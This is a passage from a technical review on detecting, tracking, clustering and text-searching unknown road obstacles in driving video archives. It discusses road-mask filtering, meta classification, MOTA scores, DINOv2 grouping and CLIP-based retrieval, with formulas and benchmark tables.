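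Shoeb and colleagues fill such holes with morphological closing. The software first adds every pixel within a set distance of the road, then removes every pixel within the same distance of the new edge. The outer edge ends up roughly where it was, but a hole that the first step filled completely stays filled because it no longer has an edge. With a distance of 20 pixels, for example, closing fills a round hole up to 40 pixels wide. A larger hole stays open, so the distance has to be long enough for large obstacles close to the camera. If it is too long, closing also covers things that don't belong to the road, such as a narrow traffic island. The software then keeps only the detections inside the closed mask.

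Many false alarms come from objects on the sidewalk, where things outside the Cityscapes classes, such as rubbish bins, often stand. A detector correctly flags these as unknown, but they are not road obstacles, and they are mistaken for obstacles when the predicted road area extends past the kerb. To measure the effect, Shoeb and colleagues replaced the predicted road area with the labelled one. The component-level F1 score rose from 53.6 to 68.9 on SOS and from 48.5 to 73.9 on WOS, but only from 60.2 to 63.9 on CARLA-WildLife. Errors in the predicted road area therefore accounted for about half of the gap to a perfect score on WOS.

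Varghese and colleagues found that their segmentation model's road masks tend to stop a few pixels short of kerbs and guardrails, which leaves thin strips that look like obstacles. They widen the mask so that these strips count as road, but this can also hide small obstacles near the edge. Their software then discards very small regions and regions at the border of the image.

The region of interest removes only false alarms outside it. LARAD, the detector by Mu and colleagues, wrongly flagged distant mountains and a carriage. Restricting detections to the road would remove the mountains but keep a carriage in the lane. A search for unknown objects should arguably keep such a carriage, since Cityscapes has no class for carriages.

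### Meta classification

Shadows and manhole covers lie on the road, so the region of interest does not remove them. Meta classification uses a second, small model to predict whether a detected segment is a false alarm. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020) applied it to unknown objects in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*. Their maximized entropy training makes a network more sensitive to such objects but also produces many false detections, which the second model is meant to remove.

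For each segment, the software computes the mean and variance of three measures of pixel uncertainty: the entropy, the softmax score (one minus the highest class probability), and the sum of that score and the second-highest class probability. It computes these separately for the segment's interior and boundary, because networks tend to be uncertain along the outline of any object. It also computes features describing the segment's size, shape and position. Shape helps identify false segments because they are often ragged, with many boundary pixels for their size.

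A logistic regression then combines the features $x_1, \dots, x_n$ into a probability that the segment is a real obstacle:

$$P(\text{real}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_n x_n)}}$$

A weighted sum of 2 gives a probability of 88%, and a sum of −2 gives 12%. Fitting the weights $w$ requires labelled examples, in which a segment counts as real if it overlaps an obstacle by even one pixel. Once fitted, the model needs no labels, because it computes every feature from the network's output. Engineers can inspect the weights to see why the model rejected a segment. Chan and colleagues found that entropy had the most influence.

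On the 1,203 test images of LostAndFound, with a threshold of 0.3 on an entropy scale from 0 to 1, the detector raised 8,068 false alarms and missed 191 obstacles. Meta classification cut the false alarms to 290 but increased the missed obstacles to 308. Raising the threshold to 0.6 instead left 327 false alarms and 613 missed obstacles. Meta classification is therefore a much better filter than a stricter threshold, although it discarded 117 obstacles that the detector had already found.

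If those rates applied to an archive, one hour recorded at ten frames per second would produce about 240,000 false alarms before meta classification and 8,700 after it, which is still too many for people to review one by one.

The LostAndFound result also depends on labelled obstacles from the same dataset, which the owner of an archive may not have. An appendix to *Two Video Data Sets for Tracking and Retrieval* tests how well the model works when trained on a different dataset. On SOS, F1 was 50.3 when the model was trained on other SOS sequences but 35.8 when it was trained on the simulated CARLA-WildLife. On CARLA-WildLife, training on SOS instead lowered F1 only from 47.6 to 45.5. Simulated obstacles were thus a poor substitute for real ones here, and labelling a few sequences from one's own cameras is probably worth the effort.

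Detectors that score whole segments need less of this cleanup, but the one by Shoeb and colleagues can miss small obstacles that lie between SAM's evenly spaced prompts. They considered placing prompts only where the segmentation network is uncertain, which would help with some small objects but miss every obstacle that the network confidently labels as road.

### Linking detections into tracks

The tracker in this search system goes back to Maag, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2019), in *Time-Dynamic Estimates of the Reliability of Deep Semantic Segmentation Networks*. It needs no training, because it only compares the positions and overlaps of segments. In each frame it takes the largest segments first and goes through five steps:

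1. It merges segments less than 10 pixels apart, since a detector often breaks one obstacle into pieces.
2. It shifts each segment from the previous frame by its last movement and looks for a new segment at that place. If it finds none, it accepts a new segment whose centre is close enough to the old one.
3. It matches the remaining segments by their overlap with the unshifted old segments. An overlap of 35% of the new segment's pixels is enough, and so is a smaller one if no other new segment overlaps more.
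4. It bridges gaps by fitting a straight line through an obstacle's centres in recent frames and predicting the current position. A new segment within 50 pixels of this point gets the old identifier, so a track can survive a few frames in which something hid the obstacle or the detector missed it.
5. It gives a new identifier to every segment that is still unmatched.

The distance in step 2 takes direction into account. If $\bar{k}$ is the centre of the old segment, $\bar{j}$ the centre of the new one and $t$ the current frame, it is

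$$d = \lVert \bar{j}_t - \bar{k}_{t-1} \rVert + \lVert (\bar{k}_{t-1} - \bar{k}_{t-2}) - (\bar{j}_t - \bar{k}_{t-1}) \rVert$$

The distance is the sum of how far the centre has moved and how much this movement differs from the previous one. Suppose a dog's centre moved 10 pixels to the right in the last step. A new detection 14 pixels further right has a distance of 14 + 4 = 18, well below the limit of 100. A detection 60 pixels to the left has a distance of 60 + 70 = 130, so the software does not link it to the dog.

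Shoeb and colleagues say their version of the tracker has no motion model, so it relies on obstacles changing little between frames. At 50 km/h, a car moves 0.56 m between frames at 25 frames per second but 1.4 m at 10, so tracks probably break more easily in recordings with low frame rates.

Merging also mistakenly turns two bags lying side by side into one obstacle. *OoDIS* (2024) introduces a benchmark for separating individual unknown objects, because a map of flagged pixels contains too little information for tracking.

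When Shoeb and colleagues gave the tracker perfect detections, its tracks were almost perfect. Most tracking errors therefore come from the detector or the filters.

Tracks can in turn improve the filter. In 2019, Maag and colleagues gave the meta classifier a segment's features from the current frame and up to ten earlier ones. They worked with known classes, such as cars, instead of unknown obstacles. The longer history and stronger classifiers together raised accuracy by 6.8 percentage points over a linear model that used single frames. On real footage, the best classifier gained less from the extra frames, so part of the improvement came from the classifier itself.

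### Why short tracks are dropped, and what goes with them

Shoeb and colleagues discard every track shorter than ten frames, reasoning that an informative obstacle stays in view for a while and that many false alarms appear only briefly. In Maag and colleagues' 2022 experiments, the same limit reduced the number of detected segments from 1,437 to 888 on SOS and from 1,266 to 1,026 on CARLA-WildLife.

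Some false alarms last as long as real obstacles. A manhole cover, for example, stays in view as long as a box in the same place. For WOS, the researchers raised the minimum track length to 25 frames, but *Two Video Data Sets for Tracking and Retrieval* still shows groups of false detections of legs, sidewalks and shadows.

The rule also removes real obstacles that are visible only briefly. Ten frames last 0.4 seconds at 25 frames per second but one second at 10 frames per second, and a car at 50 km/h covers 14 m in one second. At the lower frame rate, a dog that runs out from behind a parked car and is hit within a second would leave no track, even though investigators of such a collision would want to find the recording.

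A minimum track length is more likely to remove small obstacles than large ones. In the 2019 study by Maag and colleagues, segments of known classes lasted 4.4 frames on average, but those with at least 1,000 interior pixels averaged 19.9. Obstacles can also be lost when their tracks break. If a dog is visible for 16 frames and its track breaks in the middle, both halves fall below the limit and the dog is left out of the archive's index. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) reports that broken tracks were a common cause of missed scenes in a search for driving manoeuvres.

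A limit in seconds would at least apply equally to all cameras. Storing short tracks separately would probably be better still, so that investigators can include them when a search finds too little.

### Tracking accuracy

Multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA) combines three kinds of error. With FN missed obstacles, FP false alarms and IDSW changes of identifier, each added up over all labelled frames, and GT the number of times an obstacle appears in those frames,

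$$\text{MOTA} = 1 - \frac{\text{FN} + \text{FP} + \text{IDSW}}{\text{GT}}$$

Suppose obstacles appear 100 times. A tracker that misses 30 of these appearances, raises 20 false alarms and changes an identifier twice has a MOTA of 0.48. With 120 false alarms instead of 20, its MOTA is −0.52. MOTA can be negative because the number of false alarms has no upper limit.

The 2022 baseline of Maag and colleagues combined maximized entropy, meta classification and the five-step tracker. It had a MOTA of −0.08 on SOS and 0.40 on CARLA-WildLife. Software that reported nothing would have scored 0, which is better than the baseline did on SOS. But the baseline "mostly lost" (tracked in less than 20% of the frames) only 3 of 26 obstacles on SOS and 8 of 62 on CARLA-WildLife. These counts are more useful than MOTA for judging an archive search, which can tolerate false tracks better than missed obstacles.

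The low score on SOS came mainly from false alarms. With a meta classifier trained on SOS itself, MOTA rose to 0.31, and the number of mostly lost obstacles stayed at three.

Shoeb and colleagues later replaced maximized entropy with RbA, the "Rejected by All" detector. This table shows how MOTA changed with the detector and the filters:

| Version | SOS | WOS | CARLA-WildLife |
|---|---|---|---|
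| Maximized entropy | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| RbA | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| RbA without meta classification | −1.57 | −0.99 | −0.69 |
| RbA with the true road mask | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

Changing the detector made much less difference than removing meta classification. On SOS and WOS, it also mattered less than correcting the road mask. A team with a reasonable detector would therefore do well to improve its road mask before looking for a better detector.

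Some kinds of object were lost more often than others. In CARLA-WildLife, the 2022 baseline mostly lost each of the four crows and each of the three piles of folded cartons. It mostly tracked each of the five jet skis and lost none of the five dogs. Flat and narrow objects were generally the hardest, and the F1 for a crutch on SOS was zero. An archive built this way would contain many dogs but few flat boxes, even if cars encountered both equally often.

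Detection also gets worse with distance. On CARLA-WildLife, pixel-level AUPRC was 71.1 for obstacles 4 to 8 m away, 22.2 at 20 to 40 m and 1.7 beyond 40 m. In the test videos the car drives up to the obstacle, which gives the detector a close view. If a driver in ordinary traffic sees debris early and changes lane, the detector may never get that view.

### Detectors that use several frames at once

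A tracker corrects the output of a detector that processes each frame separately. The alternative is a detector that processes several frames together. In *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation*, Rai, Karthik and colleagues (2025) tested nine existing single-image methods and two existing video models, and added two video models of their own. They used four benchmarks: SOS, LostAndFound, LidarSOD from India, and a new one called Apolloscape-Road-Obstacle (AsRO). AsRO has 12,480 frames from China, in sequences averaging about 1,200 frames. Its obstacles are traffic cones, poles, tricycles and dustbins.

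To measure flicker, they started from an existing score called video consistency. It takes the pixels that show an obstacle in every frame of a clip and computes the share that the detector also flags in every frame. A detector that flags the whole image would score perfectly, so the researchers compute the same value for the background and combine the two in a harmonic mean:

$$VC^* = \frac{2 \cdot VC_{\text{obstacle}} \cdot VC_{\text{background}}}{VC_{\text{obstacle}} + VC_{\text{background}}}$$

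Flagging everything now gives a score of 0, because no background pixel remains. The score is not very informative about fast-moving objects, since there may be no single pixel that a small ball covers in every frame as it crosses the image.

Their better model, CC-SAM2, keeps SAM 2 unchanged and trains a new output stage that assigns the known classes. A pixel that fits none of these classes gets a high OoD score. The table compares it with the best single-image result on each measure, which may come from a different method each time. All values are percentages:

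| Benchmark | FPR95: best single-image / CC-SAM2 | VC*: best single-image / CC-SAM2 | F1: best single-image / CC-SAM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOS | 7.7 / 3.7 | 60.2 / 43.3 | 32.0 / 28.1 |
| LostAndFound | 22.8 / 6.2 | 52.1 / 54.2 | 46.7 / 14.7 |
| LidarSOD | 26.1 / 25.6 | 37.8 / 40.5 | 14.9 / 3.3 |
| AsRO | 64.6 / 3.9 | 1.6 / 8.3 | 0.5 / 0.5 |

CC-SAM2 produces fewer false-positive pixels at 95% recall on all four benchmarks, and its advantage is largest on the long AsRO sequences. But it separates whole obstacles less well on the other three benchmarks, and plain max logit is more consistent over time on SOS. The F1 on AsRO was only 0.5%, so no method produced usable obstacle detections there. The researchers also excluded the smallest obstacles, those under 225 pixels, from SOS and LostAndFound.

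SAM 2's extensive pretraining may explain much of the drop in false positive rates that Rai and colleagues credit to the use of several frames. In their experiments on SOS, both existing video models had a higher FPR95 than RbA, which processes one image at a time. CC-SAM2's AUPRC on SOS also fell from 65.3 to 16.9 when it received eight frames instead of two. The researchers suspect that the frames, at about three per second, were too far apart to help. Like the single-image detectors, CC-SAM2 outputs a map of obstacle pixels without identifiers, so a search system would still need a tracker.

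Evidence from a similar task, predicting which ground a robot can drive on, is more favourable to video. *SAM-VTP* (2026) does this using a memory of earlier frames. Its output flickered 31% less than that of SAM-TP, a related model that processes each frame separately, and was slightly more accurate. However, SAM-VTP also uses measured geometry, while SAM-TP receives only colour images, so the memory may not account for all of the improvement.

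## Grouping unknown obstacles by appearance

After filtering and tracking, an archive holds many unlabeled image crops of unknown obstacles. Text search requires an engineer to know what to look for, and nobody would search for "sleigh" without a reason to expect one. Comparing the crops by appearance requires no text query. An engineer can pick one crop and retrieve others that look like it, or have software sort all the crops into groups and browse those. Browsing can reveal objects that nobody thought to search for.

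### Searching with an example crop

Oberdiek, Rottmann and Fink (2020) built an early search of this kind in *Detection and Retrieval of Out-of-Distribution Objects in Semantic Segmentation*. They took a segmentation network trained on the city streets of Cityscapes and ran it on A2D2, an Audi dataset that also covers highways and countryside. They drew 2,000 of its 30,000 images at random and added every image with a tractor, a class that Cityscapes lacks, for a total of about 2,100.

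The method looks for places where the segmentation network probably did badly. A small second network estimates each predicted segment's intersection over union (IoU) with the true object from 75 measurements, such as the segment's size and the entropy along its boundary. Meta classification uses similar measurements to discard doubtful segments, whereas this method keeps them. The second network learns from Cityscapes alone, so nobody has to label unknown objects first.

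The software keeps segments with an estimated IoU below 0.5, crops the rectangle around each, and passes the crop to a network trained to classify ImageNet photos. The researchers removed the final layers, which choose a class, so the network returns its internal features. ResNet152, one of the networks used, returns 2,048 numbers per crop. Principal component analysis (PCA) can shorten this list to, for example, 50 numbers by keeping only the directions in which the crops differ most. The search then ranks all crops by the distance between their features and those of the chosen crop.

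The software flagged 77.3% of tractors measuring at least 128 × 128 pixels. Most of the tractors it missed were largely hidden behind vehicles or stood in fields. It flagged 0.82 segments per A2D2 image but 0.06 per Cityscapes test image, so it responds to unfamiliar scenes. But most of the image crops showed vegetation, highway fences, buildings or trucks, and only 1.3% showed tractors.

The design would miss many of the obstacles that matter most on the road. It considers only segments that the network labelled as one of 12 classes: wall, fence, traffic light, traffic sign and the eight classes that can move. If the network labels a dog as road, the dog becomes part of the road segment and is never cropped. The minimum size is also more than 20 times the median area of loose objects in *SearchAD*. Both problems come from the detection step, and Oberdiek and colleagues point out that engineers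 can replace this step with any of the newer detectors.

To test the search, they used the crops as queries and counted a result as relevant if it had the same A2D2 label as the query. The best mean average precision was 52.2%, with features from the DenseNet201 network. Rare classes such as poles and sidewalks did much worse, partly because a rectangle around a thin object contains mostly background.

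### Clustering tracked obstacles

Maag and colleagues extended the method to video in *Two Video Data Sets for Tracking and Retrieval*. They kept only detections tracked for at least ten frames, cropped them, and computed ResNet152 features for each crop. They then reduced each crop to a point on a two-dimensional map and grouped the points with the clustering algorithm DBSCAN.

With the settings used here, DBSCAN treats a point as dense if at least 15 points, including itself, lie within a distance of 4. Dense points within that distance of each other form one cluster, together with any other points close to them. The rest count as noise. DBSCAN doesn't require the number of clusters in advance, which suits a search for unknown objects. But it counts crops rather than encounters, so ten dogs with one crop each are too few to form a cluster, even though one dog filmed for 15 frames can form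 one. A track of ten frames passes the length filter but is too short to form a cluster by itself.

The researchers measured the result in three ways. Instance consistency is the share of an obstacle's crops that lie in its main cluster, averaged over all $p$ obstacles. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of crops of obstacle $i$ in cluster $j$,

$$CS_{\text{inst}} = \frac{1}{p} \sum_{i=1}^{p} \frac{\max_j n_{ij}}{\sum_j n_{ij}}$$

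Impurity is the average number of object types per cluster, and fragmentation is the average number of clusters per object type. Both are ideally 1. Suppose a dog has eight crops in cluster A and two in cluster B, and a ball has all ten of its crops in B. Instance consistency is then (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.9. Impurity is 1.5, because A holds one type and B holds two, and fragmentation is also 1.5.

Impurity is a strict measure because one stray crop counts as much as a hundred. But none of the measures penalizes losing obstacles that the detector missed or the filter removed.

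| Measure | SOS: all detections / tracks only | CARLA-WildLife: all detections / tracks only |
|---|---|---|
| Instance consistency | 0.87 / 0.90 | 0.86 / 0.90 |
| Object types per cluster | 2.52 / 1.79 | 2.82 / 2.17 |
| Clusters per object type | 2.82 / 1.91 | 2.25 / 1.80 |

Using tracks improved every measure on both datasets. Maag and colleagues attribute this to removing noise, since the tracks only filtered the crops and the algorithm still assigned each crop to a cluster separately. Some of the improvement may come from having fewer crops to mix up. About a tenth of an obstacle's crops still lay outside its main cluster, and assigning each whole track to the cluster that holds most of its crops would recover them.

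The low fragmentation on SOS is weak evidence that the algorithm groups similar obstacles together. The dataset has 26 obstacles of 13 types, or two per type, and the algorithm found 24 clusters, with each type spread over 1.91 of them on average. The numbers would be similar if most obstacles had their own cluster. The result on CARLA-WildLife is more encouraging, with 23 clusters for 62 obstacles, but objects of one type may look unusually alike in a simulator.

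### Distances on a t-SNE map

Both systems made their two-dimensional maps with t-SNE, a method designed for visualizing data. It converts the distances between crops into similarities $p_{ij}$ that add up to 1, does the same for the points on the map to get $q_{ij}$, and moves the points to minimize

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \ln \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Because each term is multiplied by $p_{ij}$, the sum increases sharply when two similar crops are placed far apart, but it depends little on the distance between two dissimilar crops. Near neighbours on the map are therefore fairly reliable, while the distances between groups are not. Oberdiek and colleagues describe tractors and trucks, which lie close together on their map, as semantically related, but the map alone is weak evidence for that.

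t-SNE also adjusts its scale to the number of neighbours around each crop, so it spreads out tight groups and contracts loose ones. This distorts the densities that DBSCAN uses to define clusters. Another random start or a larger set of crops can change the map, so a distance limit of 4 may split a group that it previously kept whole. Standard t-SNE has no rule for placing a new crop on an existing map, so adding one requires recomputing the map.

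Even so, t-SNE improved the 2020 search when the researchers ranked crops by straight-line distance. Ranking by cosine similarity got worse in two dimensions, as expected, because it compares only directions from the map's arbitrary centre. For a growing archive, it probably makes sense to cluster the original or PCA-reduced features and use t-SNE only to display the result.

### Appearance and category

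In their 2023 paper on text queries, Shoeb and colleagues criticize clustering by appearance because it can put objects of the same category into separate clusters. Objects with the same A2D2 label can look very different. For example, "utility vehicle" includes both trams and excavators. In one image, a trailer is labeled "tractor" although its tractor is out of view, presumably because the annotators had seen the tractor in earlier frames. Comparing single crops could not recover that label. Part of the gap between 52.2% and a perfect score therefore comes from the labels rather than the search.

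Whether grouping by appearance is a drawback depends on the purpose. It can separate a small brown dog from a large white one, which is a problem for an investigator who wants all encounters with dogs. But an engineer who wants to know why the detector missed a flat grey box may find other flat grey objects more useful, even if they aren't boxes.

Shoeb and colleagues also note that someone has to supply an example image or label the clusters by hand. Labelling a few dozen clusters is quick, and a reviewer can dismiss a whole cluster of shadows at a glance. Retrieval is harder when an investigator needs images of kangaroos but has no crop of one to search with. A picture from another source might work, but it would differ from the archive's images in camera, distance and background.

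Finally, they object that earlier systems returned single frames instead of sequences. This is true of the 2020 search, but in the video version each crop already has a track identifier that links it to the full sequence.

### Better features

ImageNet features come from a network trained to distinguish a fixed list of classes, whereas DINOv2, the general vision model that PixOOD uses, was trained without labels. *Adaptive Neural Networks for Intelligent Data-Driven Development* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) uses DINOv2 to group detected obstacles. A user looks through the groups, picks a representative crop, and retrieves the closest matches by cosine similarity. Correct matches typically scored between 0.7 and 1, so the software can drop lower-scoring results when the archive holds only a few examples.

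The researchers compared example images and typed text as queries for detected obstacles. They measured the share of crops whose most similar query was the correct one, averaged over object types, so the scores are not comparable with the 52.2% above. On SOS, image queries scored 79.8% and text queries 68.3%. On WOS, text queries scored slightly higher than image queries, at 65.1% and 63.1%. With image queries, DINOv2 also scored about 8 points higher than CLIP's image encoder, so a model trained with text is not the best choice for comparing images.

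These results probably overstate how well image search works. The example crops came from the same videos that the researchers searched, and SOS has only 20 sequences for 13 object types, so a query may often have matched other frames of the same physical object. The test therefore gives little evidence about whether a picture of one dog would find a different dog on another street. Embacher and colleagues test image queries on a much larger scale in *SearchAD*.

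The grouping step uses k-means, which divides the crops into a chosen number $k$ of clusters. The researchers picked $k$ with the elbow method, increasing it until more clusters brought little improvement. If $k$ is smaller than the number of object types, some types share a cluster and the user may never see them. The researchers recommend text search when nobody can estimate the number of types, although browsing would be most useful in that case.

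For growing archives, Shoeb and colleagues propose a version that assigns each new crop $x$ to the nearest centre $C_j$ and moves that centre slightly towards it:

$$C_j^{\text{new}} = (1 - \alpha)\, C_j + \alpha x$$

Assigning each new crop to the nearest existing cluster avoids clustering the whole archive again. However, this method cannot create new clusters, so a new kind of obstacle, such as the first kangaroo, also joins an existing one. Engineers could set aside crops that are far from every cluster centre and review them separately.

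Newer features may also help to find objects without a dedicated detector. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that DINOv2 is poor at locating unlabelled objects, partly because of artifacts in its features, and that DINOv3 improves on the earlier models by 5.9 points on one collection of everyday photographs. Sorting the objects is a separate problem. *VESPA* (2025) combines camera and lidar data to find road users in the nuScenes driving dataset without human labels. It scored lower with eight classes than with three, which merged similar classes such as bicycle and motorcycle. Crops of rare debris are probably no easier to tell apart than those classes.

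### Discovering categories and naming them

*Open-World Panoptic Segmentation* (Sodano, Magistri and colleagues, 2024) adds clusters as new kinds of object appear, instead of fixing their number in advance. Its network, Con2MAV, stores an average feature vector for each known class. When an unknown pixel's features resemble none of the stored vectors, they start a new cluster. Similar pixels in later images join that cluster and update its average, so the same kind of object keeps the same identifier across images.

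Sodano and colleagues tested their network on PANIC, a set of 800 images from Bonn with 58 categories absent from Cityscapes, including electric scooters and forklifts. On average, 78.3% of the pixels in a discovered category belonged to one true class, and 77.6% of a true class's pixels fell into one discovered category. But the mean IoU for unknown classes was only 20.2%, compared with 61.6% on an easier dataset with three unknown classes (trains, motorcycles and bicycles). The network raised few false alarms on PANIC but missed some of the unknown objects, so detection may have limited the results more than grouping did. The task is also broader than finding obstacles on the road, because the objects could be anywhere in the image.

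*Video Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) extends category discovery to video, using a small labelled set of known classes and a large unlabelled set containing both known and unknown classes. It lists autonomous driving as one application.

A discovered category can be useful for retraining even without a name. In *Towards Unsupervised Open World Semantic Segmentation* (2022), each cluster that is large or dense enough becomes a new class, named or not. People browsing an archive need names, which software can now suggest. *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (Reichard, Brasch and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP to mark regions that match no known class. It takes candidate words from a dictionary or an image-tagging model. In the dictionary version, it finds the pixels that match each word better than any known class, then chooses the word whose pixels best cover the unknown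 region.

On 60 web photographs, the similarity in meaning between these names and human labels was 0.44 with one dictionary, 0.50 with another and 0.69 with the tagging model, where 1 is a perfect match. Some mismatches are harmless, such as "Indian elephant" where the human label was "elephant". These names remove the need for an example image or a hand-labelled cluster, but some of them are wrong.

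However, Reichard and colleagues' software names each image separately. Sodano and colleagues warn that such automatic labelling can give equivalent objects different names in different images, or names at different levels of detail. An archive might then list the same dog as "dog", "terrier" and "animal" in a single drive. Grouping the tracks first and naming each group once would reduce this problem if the groups are accurate.

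## Finding recorded obstacles with a text query

Engineers don't need a name for every group of crops if they can search the crops by text. Shoeb and colleagues' 2023 system uses the vision-language model CLIP to compare a typed word with the crops of every tracked obstacle, so an engineer can look for a kangaroo without having a picture of one.

### Training CLIP on images and captions

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. To cover many subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 words and phrases, and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each. They started the list with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia.

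Each training step uses a batch of 32,768 pairs. The software computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text, which makes more than a billion combinations, and training raises the similarity of the true pairs relative to all the others. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of image $i$ and text $j$, the loss for image $i$ is

$$\ell_i = -\ln \frac{e^{s_{ii}/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/T}}$$

The fraction is a softmax over all texts in the batch, so the loss is small when the image is much closer to its own text than to any other. A second term compares each text with all images in the same way. The temperature $T$ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss, and training adjusts it along with the encoders. Radford and colleagues first tried to predict the words of each caption, but matching images to whole captions was about four times as efficient.

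Suppose $T$ is 0.01, the lowest value allowed, and a picture of a dog has a similarity of 0.26 with "dog" and 0.22 with "bag". If these were the only two texts, the softmax would give "dog" a probability of 98%. Training therefore does little to push the similarity of a true pair close to 1. *Adaptive Neural Networks for Intelligent Data-Driven Development* (Shoeb et al., 2025) reports that correct text matches scored only between 0.25 and 0.38, and attributes this to CLIP's "modality gap", meaning that images and texts occupy separate parts of the shared space.

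The best version of CLIP classified 76.2% of ImageNet test photos correctly without using any of that dataset's 1.28 million labelled training examples. It did poorly at recognizing German traffic signs and at estimating the distance to the nearest car. In an archive search, it is therefore better suited to finding a kind of object than to judging a traffic situation.

### Scoring a track by its best crop

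Shoeb and colleagues used a small version of CLIP, whose image encoder (ViT-B/32) divides each picture into patches of 32 × 32 pixels. It computes an embedding $\mathbf{g}_j$ for each of the $n$ crops in a track. When a user types a query, the text encoder converts it into an embedding $\mathbf{f}$, and the software computes its cosine similarity with every stored crop. The score of the track is the highest of these values:

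$$S = \max_{1 \le j \le n} s(\mathbf{g}_j, \mathbf{f})$$

If $S$ reaches a chosen threshold, the system returns the whole track and the video sequence it came from.

In this invented example, a car approaches a dog on one drive and a brown bag on another. The numbers are the similarities of the crops with the query "dog":

| Distance | Dog track | Bag track |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 30 m | 0.21 | 0.26 |
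| 20 m | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 10 m | 0.27 | 0.15 |

With a threshold of 0.25, the closest view of the dog scores high enough for the system to return the whole track, including three views that would have fallen below the threshold on their own. Investigators need those distant views most, because they show what the perception system received while the car still had room to brake. But the system also returns the bag, because its blurred crop at 30 m happens to resemble a dog and the clearer crops that follow cannot lower the track's maximum score.

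Averaging over the track would separate the two, giving 0.23 for the dog and 0.20 for the bag. But if the dog's track had another ten distant crops at 0.19, its average would also fall to 0.20. Averaging only the three best crops might be a reasonable compromise, giving 0.24 for the dog and 0.21 for the bag. Shoeb and colleagues tested only the maximum.

Taking the maximum also makes false matches more likely for long tracks, because they contain more crops that could be misleading. If each crop of a wrong object had a 0.5% chance of passing the threshold, a track of 48 crops would produce a false match 21% of the time and a track of 288 crops 76% of the time. Neighbouring crops look alike, so the true difference is probably smaller. Real tracks do vary this much in length, as the three that Shoeb and colleagues show for the query "dog" have 152, 288 and 48 frames.

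These three tracks score 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22, while three tracks for "ball" score 0.33, 0.33 and 0.25. A threshold of 0.25, the lower limit from the 2025 paper, would return all three ball tracks but only one of the three dog tracks shown in the first paper. An investigator who must not miss anything should probably read down a ranked list for each query instead of using one threshold for all queries.

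CLIP-type models are generally less accurate on small crops. In *LR0.FM*, Pathak, Marjit and colleagues (2025) tested how well 66 versions of ten such models classified photos shrunk to as little as 16 × 16 pixels. Accuracy began to fall below 64 × 64 pixels. The models often confused similar things, such as a vulture and a bald eagle, so a distant dog may at least come up in a search for "animal". Larger models handled low resolution better, so the small model that Shoeb and colleagues chose is at a disadvantage.

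Archiving only the scenes in which a detector finds obstacles saves transmission bandwidth and cloud storage. However, if engineers delete the other recordings, a better detector cannot later find the obstacles that the first one missed.

### Objects outside the driving model's classes

Text search is possible because CLIP and the driving model learned from very different data. None of the driving model's 19 Cityscapes labels fits a dog, but CLIP's training texts covered half a million words and phrases. The detector therefore only has to detect that something on the road fits none of the 19 classes, and CLIP can then match it with the word "dog".

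A text query can find only objects that the detector flagged, because the archive contains no crops of anything else. If the driving model correctly labels a bicycle, the detector should not flag it, so investigators looking for bicycles would have to search the driving model's labels instead. A dog that the detector scores as ordinary road is also missing from the archive, even if CLIP would have recognized it.

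Some objects are unlike anything in either model's training data, such as an unusual machine part that fell off a truck. The detector may still flag the part because it doesn't have to identify it. CLIP then embeds the crop like any other, because it has no way to mark an image as unfamiliar. The embedding will lie near those of similar-looking objects, and a query with the part's proper name will probably fail. An ordinary description such as "rusty metal object" may work, as may browsing the clusters. After an accident, investigators can also take a crop from the recording of the accident and search by image.

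Language embeddings can also help flag unfamiliar scenes without a text query. *2COOOL* (2025), which introduces a workshop on road hazards outside the labelled classes, describes a method by Greer and Trivedi that uses these embeddings to select novel driving scenes for human annotation.

Some newer detectors, such as VL-Anomaly by He and colleagues, depend on captioned images, as the search model does. Song and Lee (2025), in *Leveraging Text-Driven Semantic Variation for Robust OOD Segmentation*, train another with text prompts for unknown objects, chosen at various distances in meaning from the known classes. Relying on captioned images may improve detection, but it could also make the detector and the search model fail on the same objects. For an archive, it seems sensible to run at least one detector that learned without captions, such as PixOOD.

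### Crops compared with full frames

In their first experiment, Shoeb and colleagues took detections and tracks from the labels, so errors could come only from matching text to images. They compared three search methods on SOS, WOS and CARLA-WildLife. One embedded full frames, one embedded each crop separately, and one scored whole tracks by their best crop. Crops did clearly better than full frames, and tracks improved the results further because they linked distant views to closer ones.

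The advantage of crops is plausible because a full-frame embedding must represent the road, buildings and traffic as well as one small obstacle. Outside driving, *Zero-Shot Visual Classification with Guided Cropping* (2023) similarly reports that cropping improves CLIP's classification, in tests that include 2,334 photos whose objects fill at most a fifth of the image.

However, the comparison favoured crops, because the software used labels to locate every obstacle. A real detector misses some obstacles, while a full-frame search at least keeps every frame in the index. Shoeb and colleagues plotted the comparison as curves but gave no AUPRC for full frames, so it is hard to judge how much of the crops' advantage would remain with a real detector.

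### Results for the whole system

The second set of experiments used real detections. The queries were the names of the object types in each dataset. This table gives the AUPRC of the search, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Version | SOS | WOS | CARLA-WildLife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximized entropy | 37.53 | 26.03 | 26.33 |
| RbA | 52.44 | 58.83 | 37.48 |
| RbA with the true road region | 65.01 | 64.59 | 40.87 |
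| RbA without meta classification | 24.29 | 32.55 | 35.95 |
| Perfect detections and tracks | 81.85 | 75.56 | 75.81 |

Even with perfect detections, the search scores 18 to 24 points below perfect. Most of this loss probably comes from CLIP's matching, though the scoring rule may add to it. A returned crop counts as correct only if the queried object covers most of the pixels in its rectangle. Taken literally, this rule would count a correctly found crutch as an error if it lay diagonally across its crop. The rule also counts crops instead of encounters, so long tracks influence the score more than short ones.

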